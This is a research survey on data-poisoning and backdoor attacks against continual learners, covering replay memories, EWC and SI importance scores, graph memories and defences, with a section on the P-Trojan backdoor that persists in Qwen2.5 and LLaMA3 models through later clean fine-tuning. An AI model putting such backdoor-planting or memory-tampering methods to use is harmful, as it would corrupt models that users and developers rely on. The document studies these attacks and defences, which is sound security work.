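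They also compared their attacks with BadNets, an older attack that uses a fixed trigger. In an example with generative replay on CIFAR-10, BadNets stopped working at the third task. This seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that a generator preserves a fixed white square almost perfectly. The difference may come from the data, because generators reproduce simple digits far better than photographs. Kang and colleagues also poisoned a quarter of the images in their test.

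The latent attack may be less durable in the class-incremental setting. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* (2026) reports that the leading earlier attack relies on certain neurons staying stable from task to task, which they do not do in this setting. That description fits the latent attack. The paper's own method places the backdoor in the network's early layers, which change less, and trains the trigger to work on a series of simulated later models. It kept a high success rate on all the benchmarks, while the attacks it was compared with weakened considerably.

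In *Attack on Prompt*, Nguyen, Tran and Ho (2025) also simulated later states of the victim, to plant backdoors in learners that adapt a model through small learned prompts. Developers use such learners when they cannot keep old data, so these backdoors too must last without a replay memory.

### When clean replay protects a backdoor

Replay can also help a backdoor when the replayed data contains no poison. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who plants a backdoor in a language model, publishes the model and has no further contact with it. Users then fine-tune it on their own clean data, first on the task the attacker targeted and then on unrelated ones.

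The P-Trojan attack chooses trigger words so that learning the backdoor and learning the genuine task require similar changes to the model. Cosine similarity between the two gradients measures this, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. An ordinary trigger had a similarity of 0.20, and its success rate fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on clean film reviews. The P-Trojan trigger had a similarity of 0.60 and still worked 100% of the time. This comparison involves only two triggers, which may differ in other ways.

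Cui and colleagues also derive a bound on the backdoor's loss after fine-tuning, which holds if the loss on the genuine task does not rise:

new backdoor loss ≤ old backdoor loss + (*β*/2)*Δ*² − *υΔG* × similarity

*Δ* is the largest allowed change to the parameters, *G* limits the size of the gradients, and *β* and *υ* are positive constants. The last term lowers the bound when the gradients are similar, but the middle term grows with the square of *Δ* and outweighs it when *Δ* is large. The bound therefore rules out any rise in the backdoor's loss only when *Δ* is below 2*υG* × similarity / *β*. Raising the similarity from 0.20 to 0.60 triples that limit. A user who changes the parameters by more than this limit might still remove the backdoor.

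In experiments on the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 model families, P-Trojan retained over 99% of its effectiveness through fine-tuning, including with methods that used data replay. Cui and colleagues conclude that methods designed to prevent forgetting unintentionally help the backdoor persist, because preserving the genuine task also preserves the behaviour tied to it. The replayed data here are clean, so an operator could check every stored example and find nothing wrong.

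## Can stored parameter importance be attacked?

Importance scores do the same job as a replay memory without keeping any old data. They penalize changes to the parameters that earlier tasks depend on. Judging from the formulas, anyone who could overwrite these scores could probably make the learner forget old tasks or stop it from learning new ones. The experiments described below alter new training data instead of the stored scores, and several of them still caused severe forgetting.

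### How importance scores protect a task

The best-known method of this kind is Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. When a new task arrives, the learner minimises

total loss = loss on the new task + (*λ*/2) × sum over all parameters of *F* × (*θ* − *θ*\*)²

Here *θ* is a parameter's current value, *θ*\* is its value at the end of the old task, *F* is its importance score and *λ* sets how much the old tasks count overall. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that tie each parameter to its old value, with stiffer springs on more important parameters.

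The score comes from the old task's data:

*F* = average over old examples of (derivative of the log-probability of the right answer with respect to *θ*)²

A parameter's score is high if a small change to it would greatly change the model's answers. These scores form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Near a minimum of the loss, this matrix matches the loss's second derivatives, so each score shows how steeply the old task's loss would rise if that parameter moved alone. The full matrix, which *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) also sets out, has an entry for every pair of parameters. A model with a million parameters would need a trillion entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal.

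Synaptic Intelligence (SI), from *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017), builds up its score during training. At every step, the program multiplies each parameter's change by the negative of its gradient, which estimates how much that change lowered the loss. At the end of the task it calculates

score = (sum of these contributions) / ((total change in the parameter)² + a small constant)

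Suppose the loss has a curvature of 8 and a parameter starts 3 units from its best value. Moving there in small steps lowers the loss by ½ × 8 × 3² = 36, and dividing by the squared distance, 3², gives a score of 4. If the parameter had started 1 unit away, the loss would have fallen by 4, and the score would still be 4. The score is half the curvature, regardless of the starting distance.

SI adds up the scores from successive tasks and replaces any negative score with zero. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) points out that this stops a new task from reducing the protection of earlier ones. For the same reason, an attacker who only supplies data can raise SI's scores but not lower them.

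A learner of this kind stores two numbers per parameter, the importance score and the old value, so its summary is twice the size of the model. The useful part may be much smaller. *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) found that only a limited number of parameters had high scores in a network trained with EWC.

### Overwriting a score

Consider a single parameter with an old value of 10, which the new task alone would move to 0. The new task's loss has a curvature of 1, and the penalty has a strength (*λ* × *F*) of 9. The total loss is lowest at a weighted average of the two values:

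(1 × 0 + 9 × 10) / (1 + 9) = 9

The parameter keeps 90% of its old value. If the stored importance of 9 comes from nine earlier tasks with a curvature of 1 each, the tenth task has a tenth of the total influence on the parameter.

The next table shows what happens if someone changes the stored score. The losses use the true curvatures, which the attacker cannot change.

| Change to the score | Penalty strength | Final value | Old tasks' loss | New task's loss | Total |
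|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9.00 | 4.5 | 40.5 | 45 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 0.00 | 450 | 0 | 450 |
| Multiplied by 100 | 900 | 9.99 | 0 | 49.9 | 49.9 |

Setting the score to zero erases the parameter's old value, while multiplying the score by 100 nearly stops learning. For this parameter, setting the score to zero does far more harm overall. For a parameter that old tasks hardly use, multiplying the score does far more harm. With a true penalty strength of 0.1, the total loss is 4.5 without an attack, 5 if the attacker sets the score to zero, and 41 if the attacker multiplies it by 100.

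An attacker who wants the network to forget old tasks would lower the high importance scores, which may be few. To keep it from learning new tasks, the attacker would presumably have to raise many low scores, because the network could otherwise adapt through the parameters still free to change.

The stored old values may be an even better target, because changing them could steer the model almost anywhere, while changing the scores only affects how strongly each parameter is held to its old value. If someone changed the 10 to 50 and left the score alone, training would move the parameter to 45, which suits neither the old tasks nor the new one. In SI, this change would be fairly easy to notice, because the stored values should exactly match the model's parameters at the start of each task.

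These results are derivations for one parameter, and a real network has millions that interact. But ordinary comparisons of EWC with plain training show what happens when every score is set to zero, because that turns EWC into plain training. In *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained a network on five tasks, each with the pixels of handwritten digits scrambled in a different order. Its final accuracy on the first task was 90.3% with EWC and 80.6% with plain training. When the tasks were different pairs of digits, the figures were 43.2% and 40.2%, so an attacker who erased the scores there would have gained very little.

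Making all the scores equal is also harmful. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues penalized changes to every parameter equally, again with scrambled digits, the network forgot the first task less severely than with plain training but could not learn the second properly. The protection depends on the differences between scores, so an attacker could do damage without changing their total.

### Distorting scores through the data

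Scores also depend on the data used to calculate them. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that 200 images were enough for a stable EWC estimate on CIFAR-10. One bad example among 200 may seem negligible, but the formula squares the gradients. If 199 images each have a gradient of 0.1 for some parameter and a mislabeled image has a gradient of 1, the sum of squares rises from 2 to about 3. That one image raises the score by half. (This assumes that the program uses the given labels. Some versions of EWC use the model's own predictions.)

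SI has a similar weakness. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) explains that, with plain gradient descent, a parameter's total contribution is proportional to the sum of its squared updates. Contradictory labels that push a parameter back and forth would make this sum large while keeping the net movement small, and both effects raise the importance score. The learner would then overprotect that parameter.

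A corrupted replay memory could distort importance scores as well. Most of the learners in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* that combine SI with replay calculate importance from the loss on new and replayed examples together. In those learners, a false exemplar would affect both the current update and the penalty on every later update.

### Why ordinary training already threatens old tasks

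Erasing a score does harm only if training on the new task then moves the parameter in a damaging direction. The old task is sensitive to very few of the millions of directions in which a network can change, but Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, found that ordinary training moves the network in those directions far more often than chance would predict.

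One study trained networks on two tasks in turn, without any protection, and measured how sharply the old task's loss curved in each direction. Nearly 10% of the new task's update, by squared length, lay in the 0.06% of directions with the highest curvature, compared with about 0.06% for a random update. The pattern held even when the old task was classifying photographs and the new one was judging the sentiment of text.

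Their approximation for the damage is

rise in old loss ≈ ½ × alignment × (size of update)² × average curvature

where alignment is the curvature along the actual update divided by the average curvature over all directions. In their experiments it was on the order of 1,000, so the new task did about a thousand times as much damage as a random change of the same size.

The likely cause is that training on the old task leaves the network's weight matrices with low rank, so they respond strongly to only a few patterns. The new task's signals and gradients pass through these matrices, which channel the updates into the few directions the old task depends on. The effect occurs only in networks with at least two layers. Peng and colleagues prove this only for linear networks, for the first step of new training, and for new data made by randomly rotating the old data, but their measurements include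 standard image networks.

The effect is called implicit because no attacker is involved. It suggests that someone who erased the right importance scores would not need to steer later training, because training on a clean new task would complete the attack.

### False memories

The earliest of these attacks on EWC was a backdoor. In *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) trained a network on five digit tasks. They added a small grey square and a false label to 1% of the training images in later tasks, but left the first task clean. The network still misclassified test images from the first task when they carried the square. They call this a false memory because the first task's training data had not been poisoned.

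The paper reports accuracy on test sets that mix ordinary and triggered images. From the sets with half of each, one can work out the accuracy on triggered images alone:

| Tasks poisoned | Scrambled digits: no trigger | Scrambled digits: trigger | Digit pairs: no trigger | Digit pairs: trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | – | 98.1% | – |
| 2 to 5 | 98.0% | 39% | 98.6% | 54% |
| 4 and 5 | 98.0% | 83% | 98.3% | 54% |
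| 5 only | 98.1% | 85% | 96.4% | 54% |

The model hardly forgot the first task, despite the paper's title, and accuracy without the trigger stayed within two points of the clean result. On scrambled digits, the backdoor was rather weak unless the attacker poisoned every later task. On digit pairs, where guessing would score about 50%, poisoning the last task was enough.

In a follow-up, Umer and Polikar (2021), in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, used a much fainter trigger, a frame around the digit only 3% brighter than the black background. The tasks were digits rotated by different angles, and the attacker again poisoned 1% of the images in every task after the first. At test time, every first-task image except the zeros carried the frame:

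| Method | First task, no attack | First task, trigger added |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 88.2% | 9.7% |
| Online EWC | 87.1% | 9.7% |
| SI | 88.3% | 11.1% |
| Deep generative replay | 95.5% | 11.6% |

The false label was "0", and about 10% of the images were real zeros, so the attack worked on nearly every triggered image. Accuracy on the other four tasks changed by about one point or less. The attack may have been stronger than the earlier one because rotated digits resemble each other more than scrambled ones do, which makes it easier for the backdoor to carry over between tasks. For generative replay, the attacker also needed images from the first task to hide in the later tasks.

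Both papers argue that the learner's protection against forgetting also protects the backdoor. This is plausible, since importance scores calculated on poisoned data would also mark the parameters behind the backdoor as important. But neither paper tested this. The last task in every run was poisoned, so the model never trained on a clean task afterward that might have made it forget the trigger.

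### Making one old task fail

Han and colleagues aimed to make the model actually forget a task, without needing a trigger at test time. Their attacker has the current model and the training data for every task, and wants to ruin performance on one old task without affecting the others. The attacker trains a small network to add faint noise to the new task's images. During this training, the attacker simulates the victim's next updates, rewarding noise that raises the loss on the target task and penalising noise that changes the model's answers on the others.

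These are the final accuracies on the target task, with scrambled digits:

| Method and target | No attack | Random noise | Designed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, task 1 | 90.3% | 86.6% | 60.1% |
| EWC, task 2 | 94.9% | 93.6% | 56.3% |
| SI, task 1 | 91.0% | 91.5% | 51.9% |
| SI, task 2 | 96.1% | 95.6% | 56.2% |

Accuracy on the newest task stayed above 95% throughout, so testing that task alone would again miss the damage. The attack was much weaker on digit pairs. For example, it lowered EWC's accuracy on the first task from 43.2% to 38.3%, and its effect on the other tasks was erratic.

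On scrambled digits, altering the data did more damage than losing the importance scores. Accuracy on the first task was 60.1% after EWC training with intact scores and altered data, compared with 80.6% after plain training on clean data.

One likely reason is that diagonal scores treat each parameter separately. Suppose an old task's loss is half the square of the sum of the changes in 100 parameters, each with a score of 1. If all 100 move by 0.1 in the same direction, the penalty (with *λ* = 1) is ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5, but the loss rises by ½ × 10² = 50, which is 100 times as much. If half moved up and half down, the penalty would be the same but the loss would not rise at all. Designed noise can presumably produce changes like the first, although Han and colleagues did not test this explanation.

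### BrainWash

The old data can be hard for an attacker to get, since learners of this kind are often used because nobody is allowed to keep it. The BrainWash attack of Abbasi et al. needs only the current model and the data for the next task. It first approximates the old data through model inversion, which adjusts artificial images until the model confidently assigns them to an old class. Extra terms in the optimization objective favour smooth images and images whose internal features match the averages that the network recorded during training.

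The attacker then looks for small changes to the new task's images that would make a model trained on them do badly on the reconstructed old images. Solving this exactly would mean simulating all of training for every adjustment, so the attacker simulates only one training step. The attacker also assumes ordinary fine-tuning and does not need to know which continual learning method the victim uses.

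A reckless attacker tries only to make the model forget earlier tasks, while a cautious one also tries to keep accuracy on the new task high in case the victim checks it.

In the task-incremental setting, Abbasi et al. tested five methods that protect important parameters. The table gives backward transfer on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, with final accuracy on the poisoned last task in brackets. The poisoning noise could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range.

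| Last task's data | EWC | AFEC | ANCL | MAS | RWALK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | −5.2 (68.3%) | −2.9 (65.6%) | −0.1 (81.5%) | −1.8 (62.6%) | −6.0 (70.1%) |
| Random noise | −12.2 (57.5%) | −14.4 (52.4%) | −3.6 (68.5%) | −9.6 (67.5%) | −25.5 (48.8%) |
| Cautious attacker | −24.7 (42.2%) | −24.2 (49.0%) | −6.2 (53.8%) | −22.8 (50.7%) | −32.5 (47.0%) |
| Reckless attacker | −29.1 (25.5%) | −24.6 (36.9%) | −30.4 (44.3%) | −17.9 (45.0%) | −21.6 (53.5%) |

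EWC forgot over five times as much under the reckless attack. But random noise is also harmful at this strength, and for RWALK it caused more forgetting than the reckless attack. The results with a 10% limit are better evidence that the attack's design matters. Random noise left EWC's backward transfer unchanged at −5.1, while the reckless attack lowered it to −12.6.

In the table, the cautious attacker unexpectedly caused more forgetting than the reckless one against MAS and RWALK, even though it gives up some forgetting for stealth. The paper reports no variation between runs, so differences of this size may be partly chance. The cautious attacker was also not especially stealthy. With EWC, accuracy on the last task fell by 26 points, a drop that anyone checking the new task would probably investigate.

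The attack worked about as well with reconstructed images as with the real old data. EWC's forgetting was 28.8 points with the reconstructed images and 28.2 with the real data, compared with 5.2 without an attack. Deleting old data therefore does little to stop an attacker who has the model. Raising *λ* weakened the attack only slightly, and very high values badly reduced the learner's overall accuracy, much as multiplying every stored score would.

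Abbasi et al. also attacked two replay methods with 1,000 exemplars, this time in the class-incremental setting:

| Method | No attack | Attacker cannot see the memory | Attacker can read the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER | −18.9 | −23.1 | −27.7 |
| ER-ACE | −9.8 | −16.6 | −17.0 |

Backward transfer fell by 4 to 9 points, compared with 24 for EWC. The settings differ too much for a fair comparison, but clean exemplars could plausibly correct some of the damage. Abbasi et al. did not let the attacker write to the memory, and they consider writing to it a much easier attack.

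Much of this forgetting may not depend on targeting old tasks. Three older poisoning attacks, none designed for continual learning, lowered EWC's backward transfer to between −19 and −23 on the same benchmark. This is consistent with the findings of Peng and colleagues. If ordinary updates already lean towards the old task's most sensitive directions, anything that makes the updates larger should increase forgetting.

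### A theory of attack and defence

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask when a learner that relies on such penalties can be defended. They model the problem as a game that repeats with every task. The attacker alters the new data, within a budget, to maximise the model's error over all tasks so far. The defender chooses the penalty, a matrix *H* that generalises EWC's scores, to minimise that error.

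The outcome depends on how many tasks the attacker poisons, how large each alteration can be, and whether the alterations shift the data in a consistent direction or average out to zero.

| Tasks poisoned | Size of alterations | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Limited | Yes | No guarantee possible |
| A constant share | Unlimited | Yes or no | No guarantee possible |
| A fixed number | Unlimited | Yes or no | Error shrinks to zero with the first defence |
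| A constant share | Limited | No | Error shrinks faster with the second defence |

"Unlimited" here means the budget grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks. "No guarantee" means that, for some problems, no choice of penalties ensures the error shrinks to zero as tasks accumulate.

The proof of the first row needs only one parameter. Suppose its true value is 10, the learner starts at 0, and the attacker adds 2 to every label in every task. Each task then pulls the parameter towards 12. With a penalty strength of 9, the distance to 12 shrinks by a tenth per task, and after 50 tasks the parameter is at 11.9. A stronger penalty would slow the attack and clean learning equally. If the penalty is so strong that the parameter never fully leaves its starting value, the parameter cannot reach 10 even without an attacker.

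When the alterations average to zero, the learner can normally cancel them by averaging over many tasks. This fails if the attacker has an unlimited budget, because the noise then grows as fast as the number of tasks.

This limit applies only to learners that have nothing but the new data and a quadratic penalty, so it does not cover a defender with some trusted old data. The proof also assumes that the attacker poisons every task, so it does not show what a defender could achieve if the attacker reached only one task in ten.

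### The two defences

The first defence looks for poisoned tasks and discards them. Checking only how far each task moves the model can flag a clean task by mistake. If a poisoned task moves a parameter from 10 to 15, the clean task after it may move the parameter back, and both moves look suspicious. Hu and Duan therefore combine the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them. If the resulting score is far above its recent average, the system discards both updates and returns to the model from two tasks earlier.

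They prove that the remaining error is at most proportional to *K*²/*T*, for *K* poisoned tasks out of *T*. This limit is the same for ten poisoned tasks out of 1,000 as for one out of ten. The proof assumes linear regression, the same true answer in every task, and an attacker who changes only labels.

In experiments with 100 tasks, ten of them poisoned at random, the check caught every attack, both for a linear layer on top of a pretrained image model and for a small network trained from scratch. With the pretrained model, accuracy barely changed under the attacks, so watching accuracy alone would have missed them. The defence can discard a clean task along with each poisoned one, and in its exact form it stores about three numbers for every pair of parameters. Keeping only diagonal entries would make it practical for large networks.

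Discarding tasks doesn't help when nearly all of them are poisoned, so the second defence accepts every task and adjusts the penalty. An attacker with a limited budget does the most damage by concentrating noise where the model is most sensitive, so the defender increases the penalty in those directions. Under EWC, a single very sensitive direction can dominate the error bound, but this defence spreads the effect over several.

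It requires noise that averages to zero and a known limit on the attacker's budget. The exact formula for the penalty also assumes that the data of all tasks vary along the same directions. The proof of faster learning covers only the case where the directions needing protection never change. On CIFAR-100, a version without that formula still learned faster under attack than ordinary EWC.

### Why the theory does not yet cover replay

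Hu and Duan represent all the information the learner keeps about the past as one quadratic penalty around the previous model. A replay memory does not fit this description, because its effect on the parameters depends on which exemplars it holds and changes as the model learns. They leave replay to future work and use iCaRL only for comparison.

iCaRL did better than EWC when the attacker poisoned ten tasks in 100, but much worse when attacks were frequent. Hu and Duan attribute the first result to iCaRL's clean exemplars and the second to its lack of a penalty term. Another possible reason for the second result is that iCaRL picks its exemplars from the incoming data, so frequent attacks may have filled its memory with poisoned ones.

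The theory also leaves out direct tampering. In its game, only the defender sets the penalty matrix, but someone with write access to the stored scores could change it too. The first defence would also be vulnerable, since it calculates its warning signal from stored penalties and earlier models.

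## What do graph learners store, and how can it be corrupted?

A graph learner classifies linked items, called nodes, such as papers that cite each other. It classifies each node partly by its neighbours, so its memory also has to keep some information about the links. The memory may hold single nodes, small pieces of the graph, or compressed versions of either. Anyone who can edit this memory may be able to change what the learner replays about a node without changing the node itself.

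A graph of four nodes is enough to work out from the formulas how far each kind of edit reaches. In an experiment with BadGCL, an attack from November 2026, the attacker controlled training only during the first task and never edited the memory, yet the backdoor still worked after 34 more tasks of clean data.

### Message passing among four papers

A graph neural network computes a node's representation by combining its features with those of its neighbours, a process called message passing. Suppose a citation network has four papers, where A links to B and C, and C links to D. Each paper has one feature, a score from 0 to 10 for how much biological vocabulary it contains. Paper A is a biology paper written almost entirely in equations, so it scores 0.

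In each round of message passing, the network replaces every paper's value with the average of that value and its neighbours' values:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| After round 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7.5 |
| After round 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 6.25 |

A's final value is (7A + 5B + 4C + 2D) / 18, where each letter stands for that paper's starting value. Paper D has no direct link to A, but its feature reaches A through C. Real networks use hundreds or thousands of features per node and usually multiply them by learned weights in every round.

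If the network has learned that values above 2 mean biology, it classifies A correctly only because of A's neighbours. A memory that stores A without its neighbours would replay a value of 0 with the label "biology". Training on that example teaches the network little about the value of 4 it will receive when A appears in its graph.

Storing the neighbours as well is the obvious remedy, but it can take too much memory. With two rounds, the memory must hold every node within two links, and that number grows roughly with the square of the average number of links per node. In a common benchmark graph of Reddit posts, the average post has 492 links. The square of that is about 242,000, more than the 232,965 posts in the whole graph. Neighbourhoods overlap, so the true count is lower, but storing them all is still impractical. Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Topology-aware Embedding Memory for Continual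 Learning on Expanding Networks*, calculated that full neighbourhoods for a Reddit memory would take about 2.2 trillion numbers, or nearly 9 terabytes.

### Storing single nodes

An early method, ER-GNN, accepts the loss of information and stores nodes without their links. Zhou and Cao (2021), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Graph Neural Networks with Experience Replay*, kept just one node per class in their main experiments. They compared three rules for choosing it:

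- **Mean of features** takes the node closest to the average of its class.
- **Coverage maximisation** takes the node with the fewest members of other classes nearby.
- **Influence maximisation** takes the node that most affects the model's loss on test nodes, which the program estimates with the influence functions of Koh and Liang.

The table shows the average forgetting in percentage points. The first two rules here measure distance between the network's representations of the nodes.

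| Rule | Cora | Citeseer | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 30.8 | 25.1 | 35.0 |
| Random node | 29.2 | 23.7 | 32.8 |
| Mean of features | 21.9 | 17.8 | 23.5 |
| Coverage maximisation | 21.0 | 17.9 | 23.2 |
| Influence maximisation | 21.1 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Storing a well-chosen node removes about a third of the forgetting, while storing a random one hardly helps. An attacker who could control which nodes are stored would therefore do real damage, even without falsifying any labels.

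Each stored node also has a large weight in the loss, because Zhou and Cao balance it so that all the stored nodes together count as much as all the new ones. On Cora, a network of scientific papers, each class has 20 training nodes, so a task with two classes adds 40. By the third task, the memory holds four nodes, each counting as much as ten new ones. A single mislabeled node would then make up a quarter of the replayed data.

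The three rules probably differ in how likely they are to select a mislabelled node. Such a node usually sits among members of its true class, and coverage maximisation penalises it for being close to them. Influence maximisation would tend to favour the same node, since mislabelled examples often have an unusually large effect on the loss.

The mean rule has a weakness specific to graphs. It can select a node based on a representation that includes the node's neighbours, but the memory stores only the node's own features. Paper A could be selected for its value of 4 but have a value of 0 in every replay. An attacker who can add links could presumably use this to get a very atypical node into the memory.

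### Storing small subgraphs

SEM (Subgraph Episodic Memory) stores each chosen node with a limited number of neighbours. Zhang, Song and Tao varied that number on two citation networks in *Ricci Curvature based Graph Sparsification for Continual Graph Representation Learning*. Keeping five neighbours at each distance was much better than keeping none, but keeping the entire neighbourhood added fairly little more, so most of a neighbourhood seems redundant.

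SEM prefers neighbours that information can reach by several short routes. It measures this with a quantity called Ricci curvature, which is higher when a link forms part of triangles or squares. Suppose an attacker attaches a fake node to paper A. By the paper's formula, the new link has a curvature of −0.67. If the attacker also links the fake node to B, the three nodes form a triangle and the curvature rises to 0, well above the −1.17 of the genuine link from A to C. The fake node would then be more likely than C to enter the memory. (In practice the program approximates curvature with a short random walk, so the ranking could come out differently.)

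Cutting a neighbourhood down also gives each remaining neighbour more influence. For a post with 492 neighbours, altering one neighbour's feature changes a simple average over the post and its neighbours by 1/493 of the alteration. If the memory keeps only five neighbours, the average changes by a sixth of the alteration. A small memory similarly gives each exemplar more influence, but here the effect occurs within a single stored example.

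### Storing one embedding per node

In the four-paper example, the final value of 4 is the only information about A that the classifier needs. Most graph neural networks cannot store such a value, because they apply learned weights between the rounds of averaging. Whenever training changes the weights, the program has to recompute the value from the whole neighbourhood.

PDGNNs, Zhang and Chen's method, avoid this by doing all the message passing first, with no learned weights. An ordinary small network then learns to classify the results. The memory stores one fixed list of numbers per node, called a topology-aware embedding, instead of the node's original neighbourhood.

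Replaying one embedding also trains the model on the node's neighbours, which Zhang and Chen call pseudo-training. Paper A's value of 4 is made up of 1.67 from B, 1.33 from C and 1 from D, with nothing from A itself. A training step that ties this value to "biology" therefore does the same to the features of B, C and D. Zhang and Chen prove an exact version of this for a linear classifier, leaving out the usual step that turns scores into probabilities. Their own classifier has two layers, so the result is best treated as a good approximation in that case.

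Pseudo-training helps if neighbours tend to share a label. On CoraFull, a citation network with 70 classes, only 57% of links join papers of the same class, compared with 81% in a network of Amazon products. With pseudo-training, an attacker who puts one false label on A also teaches the model something false about B, C and D.

When the memory is small, Zhang and Chen choose nodes with a probability proportional to the size of their neighbourhoods. On OGB-Arxiv, a network of computer science papers, they compared this with uniform random choice:

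| Share of the graph stored | Accuracy, random choice | Accuracy, large neighbourhoods favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 12.0% | 14.9% |
| 0.1% (four nodes per class) | 24.1% | 26.8% |
| 1% | 42.2% | 43.7% |
| 5% | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| 40% | 53.3% | 53.4% |

The gain is small, and it comes with a risk. A node with 1,000 others within two links is 100 times as likely to be picked as a node with ten. Someone who can add links could make a poisoned node much more likely to be picked by linking it to a well-connected one.

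### Memory size and accuracy

Most of the figures below come from Zhang and Chen, who tested the methods in the class-incremental setting with two new classes per task. For ER-GNN, the second figure in each pair comes from Zhang and colleagues' SEM experiments.

| What the learner keeps | Numbers stored for Reddit | CoraFull | OGB-Arxiv | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3.5% | 4.9% | 5.9% |
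| Single nodes (ER-GNN) | 12 million | 2.9% or 34.5% | 12.3% or 21.5% | 20.4% or 82.7% |
| Small subgraphs (SEM) | 193 million | 77.7% | 49.9% | 96.3% |
| Embeddings (PDGNNs) | 9 million | 81.9% | 53.2% | 96.6% |
| All data at once | – | 80.8% | 56.8% | 97.1% |

The two sets of ER-GNN results are too far apart to be ordinary variation. The papers share three authors, and their figures for several other methods are identical. The number of stored nodes differs, which may partly explain the gap, but neither paper gives a reason. In both sets of results, a memory with some record of the links does far better than one without.

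These memories are large by the standards of image learners. PDGNNs may keep up to 400 nodes per class. That is about 11% of the training nodes on Reddit and 14% on OGB-Arxiv. Most CoraFull classes are smaller than the limit, so the memory there averages 165 of roughly 170 training nodes per class, which is nearly the entire training set. (The total storage that Zhang and Chen give for CoraFull, 37 million numbers, fits 60 nodes per class instead, so they may have used more than one setting.)

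### One change in each kind of memory

The next table shows the value the learner would replay for paper A after a single change to the data. It has two columns for embeddings because the replayed value depends on whether the change comes before or after the program computes the embedding.

| Change | Node alone | Subgraph | Embedding, changed before | Embedding, changed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
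| None | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A's feature raised from 0 to 9 | 9 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 4 |
| D's feature lowered from 9 to 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Link between A and C deleted | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Changes to a node's neighbours can't affect a node stored alone, but an attacker can tamper with a stored subgraph through any neighbour in it, though each single change has a limited effect. If features must lie between 0 and 10, changing D alone can't bring A's value below 3, so an attacker who wanted A to look like a physics paper would have to change more than D.

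Once the program has computed and stored an embedding, later changes to the graph don't affect it. But someone with write access can replace its values with any others in one step, and the memory holds no neighbours to check the new values against. A stored subgraph has parts that can be inspected for signs of tampering, such as a link between two papers that never cited each other.

Changing A's stored label does much the same harm in all three memories because each stores the label alongside the data. The learner then replays the unchanged data with the wrong label. Where the data includes A's neighbours, pseudo-training spreads the error to them.

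How many replayed nodes a changed feature affects also depends on how the program organises the memory. If the program keeps a separate copy of D in every subgraph, altering one copy affects one replayed node. If all the subgraphs share one copy, setting D's feature to 0 also lowers C's value from 5.5 to 3. Paper B, which is three links away from D, keeps its value of 3.5.

This arithmetic leaves out the learned weights. In a subgraph memory, the current weights determine how much D matters, so the same alteration could be harmless early in training and damaging later.

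### Condensed and coarsened graphs

Some learners store no original nodes. CaT condenses each incoming graph into a small synthetic one and replays that. TACO coarsens the graph by merging similar nodes.

Suppose a program condenses the four papers into a single artificial node whose value is the average of their values after message passing, 4.81. If an attacker first lowers D's feature to 0, the artificial node's value is 3 instead, and the memory contains nothing that an auditor could recognise as the altered paper. An attacker with write access could also edit the artificial node directly, and the operator would have no genuine paper to compare it with.

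The attack in *Backdoor Graph Condensation* (2024) repeatedly adjusts the trigger while the synthetic graph is being built. Condensation might otherwise remove the backdoor, since the trigger appears on only a few nodes. Networks trained on the synthetic graph gave the attacker's label to nearly all inputs with the trigger and stayed accurate on the others. However, the attacker has to run the condensation. The result makes a poisoned condensed memory plausible, but the networks learned one fixed task, so it is not evidence about continual learning.

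### Topology-aware importance scores

TWP (Topology-aware Weight Preserving) does not need to store nodes. Like EWC, it penalises changes to important parameters, but its importance scores also reflect how much each parameter matters to message passing.

TWP works well in the task-incremental setting. On CoraFull, Zhang and Chen measured an accuracy of 94.3% with TWP, against 96.0% for training on all the data at once. In the class-incremental setting, TWP reached 62.6% on CoraFull but only 6.7% on OGB-Arxiv and 8.0% on Reddit. The last two results are barely better than no protection, so an attacker who erased the stored scores would reduce accuracy very little on those datasets.

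A change to the graph can distort such scores as the program computes them. For a simple classifier that multiplies a node's value by one weight, the gradient is proportional to the value, and an EWC-style score squares the gradient. Deleting the citation link between A and C lowers A's value from 4 to 3. If the prediction error stays the same, A's contribution to the score falls 44%, from 16 units to 9, which leaves the weight noticeably less protected.

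### When pruning removes the trigger but keeps the label

Some learners classify whole graphs, such as molecules, and can store each graph in full. *Efficient and Robust Continual Graph Learning for Graph Classification in Biology* (Zhang, Downer and colleagues, 2024) describes one such learner, PSCGL, which stores ten graphs per class in its standard setting. To save space, it removes the nodes that belong to the fewest triangles before storing a graph.

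Zhang, Downer and their colleagues also consider an attacker who poisons one task by adding a trigger to the features of some nodes and giving the graphs containing those nodes a label of the attacker's choice. They argue that pruning defends against this, because it may delete the nodes that carry the trigger.

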